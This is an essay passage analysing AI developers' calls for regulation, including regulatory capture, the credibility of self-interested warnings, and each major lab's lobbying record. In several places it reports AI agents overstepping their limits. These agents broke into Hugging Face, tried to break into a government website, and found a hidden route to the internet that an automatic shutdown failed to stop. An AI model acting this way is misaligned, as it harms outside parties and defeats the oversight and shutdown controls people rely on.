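The economic theory of regulatory capture explains why a company might ask for rules that restrict it. In *The Theory of Economic Regulation* (1971), George Stigler argued that industries often obtain regulation because it benefits them, for example by keeping out new competitors or limiting substitute products. He studied state limits on the weight of trucks, which helped railroads, since they competed with trucks for freight.

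The economist Bruce Yandle argued in 1983 that regulations often have two very different groups of supporters. Baptists in the American South wanted to ban Sunday alcohol sales because they thought drinking was wrong. Bootleggers, who sold alcohol illegally, quietly supported the ban because it closed their legal competitors for a day. The Baptists gave politicians a respectable reason to pass it.

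Yandle's theory is compatible with the Baptists being sincere and right about alcohol, but it suggests looking closely at the form of a rule. A ban on selling alcohol leaves the bootleggers in business, whereas a serious effort to catch illegal sellers would not. Similarly, a company that profits from AI regulation will probably prefer some versions to others. Andreessen applied Yandle's terms to AI in 2023 and described executives who ask for regulation as the bootleggers. The comparison is slightly too simple, since an executive can sincerely fear a disaster and also want fewer competitors.

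After Amodei's November essay, David Sacks, who co-chairs the president's council on science and technology, called the plan "regulatory capture", meaning rules that large companies can afford but startups cannot. VandeHei and Allen quote his complaint that such costs do "not work at all" for the many small, customized models that businesses use. Doescher (2026) argued in *Why Dario Amodei needs AI regulation for Anthropic to stay on top* that Anthropic cannot afford to lose its place in an "effective oligopoly" unless its revenue keeps growing extremely fast.

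The strength of Sacks's objection depends on which models the law covers. In June, Amodei wanted compulsory testing only above a threshold of computing power, which would exempt nearly all small models. In November, he said he preferred to pace AI by capability. As training becomes more efficient, a capability threshold could eventually cover models from much smaller companies. The rule would then be better at identifying dangerous models, but Sacks's objection would also be stronger unless the government paid for small companies' tests.

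The charge also doesn't explain some of the five principles well. A company in the lead would reach a capability threshold first and might have to stop while its rivals caught up, which would be a strange thing for Amodei to request if he wanted only to protect Anthropic's position. Embedded evaluators suit Anthropic better, since it already has some. If established developers as a group expected to profit from his plan, one might expect them to welcome it, but Terry (2026) reports a chilly reception outside Anthropic in *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI*.

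Sacks is not neutral either. He is a venture capitalist, and many venture capitalists invest in companies that stricter rules might burden. Nearly everyone in this debate has some interest in it, so an interest alone should not discredit anyone.

### What a self-interested warning is worth

Testimony asks you to believe something because of who says it. Its value depends on how much more likely the speaker is to say it when it is true than when it is false. Suppose you start out thinking there is a 30% chance that the danger from AI is serious, and then hear a warning from one of three people:

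| Speaker | Chance of a warning if the danger is serious | Chance of a warning if it is not | Your estimate afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Someone who gains by warning | 90% | 60% | 39% |
| Someone with nothing at stake | 80% | 10% | 77% |
| Someone who loses by warning | 40% | 2% | 90% |

The figures are invented, but the calculation is standard probability theory. For the first speaker, the result is (0.3 × 0.9) ÷ (0.3 × 0.9 + 0.7 × 0.6), or 39%. A self-interested warning is weak evidence that the danger is real, and gives no reason to think it isn't.

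You can check the reasons given in an argument yourself, so philosophers call it a fallacy to reject an argument merely because of who makes it. If a tobacco company's scientist shows that a rival's cigarettes cause cancer, you can repeat the experiment, and his salary will not change the result. Likewise, Amodei's interests do not affect whether OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, or whether being harmed gives outsiders a claim to protection.

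Developers often argue from premises that only they can check. Amodei says that AI has been advancing much faster since the summer because it helps build its successors. Outsiders can measure the models that companies release, but the evidence for what caused the speed-up is mostly in internal records. Amodei's proposal for embedded evaluators would let independent people confirm or correct such claims, so even someone who distrusts him has a reason to support it.

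Admissions are more credible than general warnings because they can embarrass a company and expose it to lawsuits. According to *小螺号｜OpenAI呼吁“踩刹车”背后* (罗, 2026), a report in The Beijing News, OpenAI has acknowledged finding about two dozen incidents of misbehavior by its agents by mid-September. An executive who wanted to advertise powerful products would be unlikely to admit that the company's agents had tried to break into a government website.

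### Four tests

Four questions help to decide how much weight a developer's call for regulation deserves: whether the rule would burden the developer itself, whether the request is specific enough to enforce, whether the company's lobbying and its leaders' donations are consistent with it, and whether the argument for it is sound regardless of who makes it. The first three help in judging whether to trust the developer, but the fourth matters most in deciding what a government should do.

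| | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind | Microsoft |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Cost to the speaker** | Some, and possibly a lot | Some from its pauses, little yet from its proposal | Unclear | Unclear |
| **Specific enough to enforce** | Partly | No | No | No |
| **Matching lobbying and donations** | Mixed | Poor for binding rules | Poor for binding rules | Too little to judge |
| **Reason stands alone** | Mostly | Yes | Yes | Suleyman's remark gives no reason |

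Anthropic has made some sacrifices for its position, delaying the training of its next model by six weeks and pushing back its release schedule. Amodei writes that the company has often given up revenue or part of its lead for the sake of its mission. Mowshowitz (2026), who wants stricter rules, accepts in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that Anthropic sometimes does the right thing against its own interests, but adds that at other times it doesn't. The political scientist Dave Karpf (2026) is less impressed. He notes in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public in September, and that Amodei was "not worried enough to delay going public".

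A rule requiring developers to wait 60 to 90 days would be easy to write into law. The capability thresholds would be much harder, because someone still has to decide which capabilities would cross a threshold and which safeguards would match it.

Anthropic does worst on lobbying, because of a draft bill it circulated in Congress. The draft, which Politico published on October 16, would have let the government block a model only if it posed a foreseeable, imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people (Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026)). The word "imminent" matters because a judge could easily find that a model with a 1-in-1,000 yearly chance of killing everyone posed no imminent risk, even though that chance amounts to 8 million expected deaths a year.

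Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, compares the draft with the FRONTIER Act, which Representatives Obernolte and Trahan introduced in July, and identifies other weaknesses. Evaluators could have certified themselves, with no official standards to meet. The Commerce Department would have had to persuade a federal court before it could stop a model, and the court would have had to consider the harm of blocking the model but not the harm of allowing it. The draft would also have overridden the frontier AI laws of California, New York and Illinois. Hashim credits the draft with good provisions on security and on models that escape containment.

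Some of this has an innocent explanation. In June the Commerce Department had forced Anthropic to withdraw two models without publishing a standard or giving detailed reasons, so the company had good cause to want a judge involved. But that month Amodei himself had proposed that the government authorize and inspect private evaluators, and the draft omitted this proposal.

The company's account of the draft has also changed. A spokesperson first said that it represented proposals Anthropic had advocated since June. After critics objected, the company promised to revise it (Stanciuc, 2026, *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*). Its head of federal affairs said the document translated existing ideas into a bill and left out some newer ones because the company was still working on them. Mowshowitz (2026) replied in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft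 Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* that circulating a bill shows what a company would settle for. On December 7, Amodei said that he had not read the text and that his team had gone beyond its task (EconoTimes, *Anthropic CEO Says Team Turned AI Framework Into Federal Legislative Text*).

Amodei's November essay is much stricter than the draft. He wrote that a federal law should mostly be "a floor rather than a ceiling", leaving states free to go further, and that obeying it should not protect a company from lawsuits. Anthropic's gift to Public First's nonprofit is also more consistent with the essay than with the draft. The next bill the company's lobbyists support will be better evidence of its position than any of these.

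OpenAI has arguably made larger visible sacrifices than Anthropic. Heath (2026) reports in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* that the company paused frontier training over the summer and moved resources into safety. It paused training again on September 26 because an agent had found a hidden route to the internet. The monitoring system detected this within 15 minutes, but the automatic shutdown failed, and it took two and a half hours for someone to stop the agent by hand. Altman also put off selling shares to the public this year, citing the remaining safety work.

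Both pauses followed accidents, so OpenAI may have had little choice. By September 11 it had nevertheless launched a new flagship model, GPT-6 Astra, and demand was so high that the company stopped accepting new subscribers to its $200 plan. Siddiqui (2026) reported in *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* that Altman talked to staff around that time about a voluntary pause with rival companies. A company short of computing power gives up less by training fewer models.

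The November proposal is hard to evaluate because it has no numbers. Altman and Brockman suggest measuring progress by perplexity, which shows how well a model predicts the next word in a text. But someone would still have to choose the score at which developers must stop, and a model can learn to hack without getting much better at predicting text. Downes (2026), in *People must remain in control of the future*, calls the proposal a fancy way of saying that there are no limits. That is a little harsh, since the proposal at least publicly commits its signatories to proving their safeguards first, but no regulator could enforce it as written.

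OpenAI's political record also suggests opposition to binding rules. Time reported in June 2023, a month after Altman's testimony, that the company had lobbied European officials not to treat its general-purpose systems as high-risk. OpenAI opposed California's SB 1047 in 2024. In May 2025, Altman told another Senate committee that requiring government approval before a release would be "disastrous" for America's lead. Brockman and his wife are among the largest donors to Leading the Future. These facts are consistent with the new memo in one respect, since an agreement among companies would not need a law. But they make it hard to cite Altman's 2023 testimony as OpenAI's present view.

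OpenAI's reason for limits holds despite these objections. Curi, Mills and Fried (2026), in *OpenAI is begging for someone to slow the AI race*, quote the company's view that racing ahead at all costs "seems absurd" once one takes the stakes seriously. A person who had never heard of OpenAI could reach the same conclusion by weighing the danger against what would be lost in a few months' delay.

Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, called Amodei's September plan a step in the right direction, and a global pact could restrain his own company along with everyone else. The pact's one principle, that humans must always control AI, is sound but far too general to enforce. Google opposed SB 1047, and in 2025 it asked the White House to support overriding state laws on frontier AI. Legislators will hear from both Hassabis and Google's lobbyists, who may disagree with each other.

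Suleyman's remark is the plainest endorsement of regulation from any of the four companies, but also the least specific, since someone who wants accident reports and someone who wants a ban could both say it. Microsoft was more specific in 2023, when it proposed licenses for highly capable models and for the data centers that run them. Because it also owns a large stake in OpenAI, a strict licensing law could burden Microsoft but also protect its investment.

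### If it is so dangerous, why build it?

Many people respond to these warnings by asking why the speakers don't just stop. Sacks made this point in September, saying the companies do not need Washington's permission to slow down (Bolt (2026), in *David Sacks Just Called Big AI’s Bluff*).

Any company is free to slow down alone, and two have done so briefly. But someone can consistently ask for a law while doing what the law would forbid. A fishing captain who knows that the fleet is catching too many fish may vote for a quota and still keep fishing, because the others will catch the fish anyway if he alone stays in port. His decision doesn't show that he is lying about overfishing, much less that a quota is a bad idea.

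It is harder to say whether the captain is right to keep fishing until the quota passes. A developer's position is even less comfortable, because continuing to build AI exposes people to a chance of death that they have not accepted. The fact that a competitor would do the same explains the developer's choice but does not obviously justify it.

Amodei thinks the danger of AI depends on how carefully people build it, rather than being fixed like the odds of a dice roll, and that the right choices can make the risk "very small". Since several companies and countries can build powerful AI, he would rather have a careful company among the leaders. Anthropic calls this "a calculated bet" in a statement that Lawfare quotes. Amodei believes a careful leader can also start a "Race to the Top" in which rivals copy its good practices. When new employees choose Anthropic because of some practice, he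 asks them to tell the companies they turned down, and those companies then become much more interested in it.

He thinks stopping would be impossible to arrange and undesirable, because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first and the world would lose great benefits. He adds that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe nobody could build AI safely.

Some evidence supports the Race to the Top. Anthropic promised in September to let in outside evaluators, and by the end of the month six companies had agreed in the White House Accord to hire outside auditors, although the White House had its own reasons for wanting this. Mowshowitz replies that Anthropic's example encourages two races, one toward better safety and one toward superintelligence. He considers even Anthropic's standards woefully inadequate. Stelling and colleagues graded Anthropic's safety framework highest, but gave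 it just over a third of the available points.

The race model of Armstrong and his colleagues gives a rough idea of what the bet requires. In the version where no team knows any team's capability, including its own, a fifth company that joins four others lowers every team's safety by a fifth. To offset this, the newcomer would have to reduce the enmity between the teams by a fifth, for example from 1 to 0.8. So a careful company makes the race safer only if its influence on the other companies improves their safety by more than the added competition reduces it.

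Karpf questions who would supervise such a company. He believes Amodei is sincere, but thinks his proposals all benefit Anthropic and that he wants the public to trust the industry to regulate itself. Karpf argues that bank examiners are effective because the government sends them and can impose enormous fines, whereas evaluators who work in Anthropic's offices for a fraction of what its employees earn may hope for a job there. He compares these evaluators to the auditors at Arthur Andersen who failed to expose the fraud at Enron.

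Karpf is persuasive about evaluators who depend on a company's permission, but less so about what Amodei wants. Even in September, Amodei asked governments to require evaluators at every frontier company. *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight* (Stanton, 2026) reported that in November he warned that the public should not trust big technology companies to regulate themselves. The best way to address Karpf's worry would be for the government to choose the evaluators and pay them from a fee on all developers. Anthropic's October draft did not require this.

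The moral case for a company to stop unilaterally does not depend on what its rivals do. In a 1973 essay, the British philosopher Bernard Williams imagined George, an unemployed chemist who opposes chemical weapons. George hears of a job developing them and knows that if he refuses it, a more enthusiastic chemist will take it and work faster. Someone who looks only at results would tell him to accept. Williams thought this ignored George's special responsibility for what he himself does. Anthropic's case for continuing is also weaker than George's case for accepting in one respect, because George would slow the research down, while Anthropic is one of the fastest companies developing advanced AI.

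Stopping could also do some good. It would leave one fewer competitor, and a company that gave up hundreds of billions of dollars would be much harder to accuse of hype. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio similarly urged individuals who put safety first to leave the frontier companies, writing in Transformer on October 8.

However, a company that stopped might lose its customers and engineers to a less careful rival. It would also lose access to the newest models, which Amodei considers essential for safety research. If the remaining companies became even slightly more reckless as a result, the people at risk would be worse off, and one developer's refusal to take part might matter little to them. It is uncertain which effect would be larger.

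Without shutting down, a developer could do more to show that it means what it says. Amodei promises to stop if he concludes that safe AI is impossible, but outsiders cannot tell what would persuade him. The company could publish the test results that would make it stop, let evaluators it cannot dismiss decide whether a model has produced them, and sign a contract to pay a large penalty if it carries on. It could also promise a much longer pause if named rivals accept the same terms, once the government had confirmed that such a deal would not break antitrust law.
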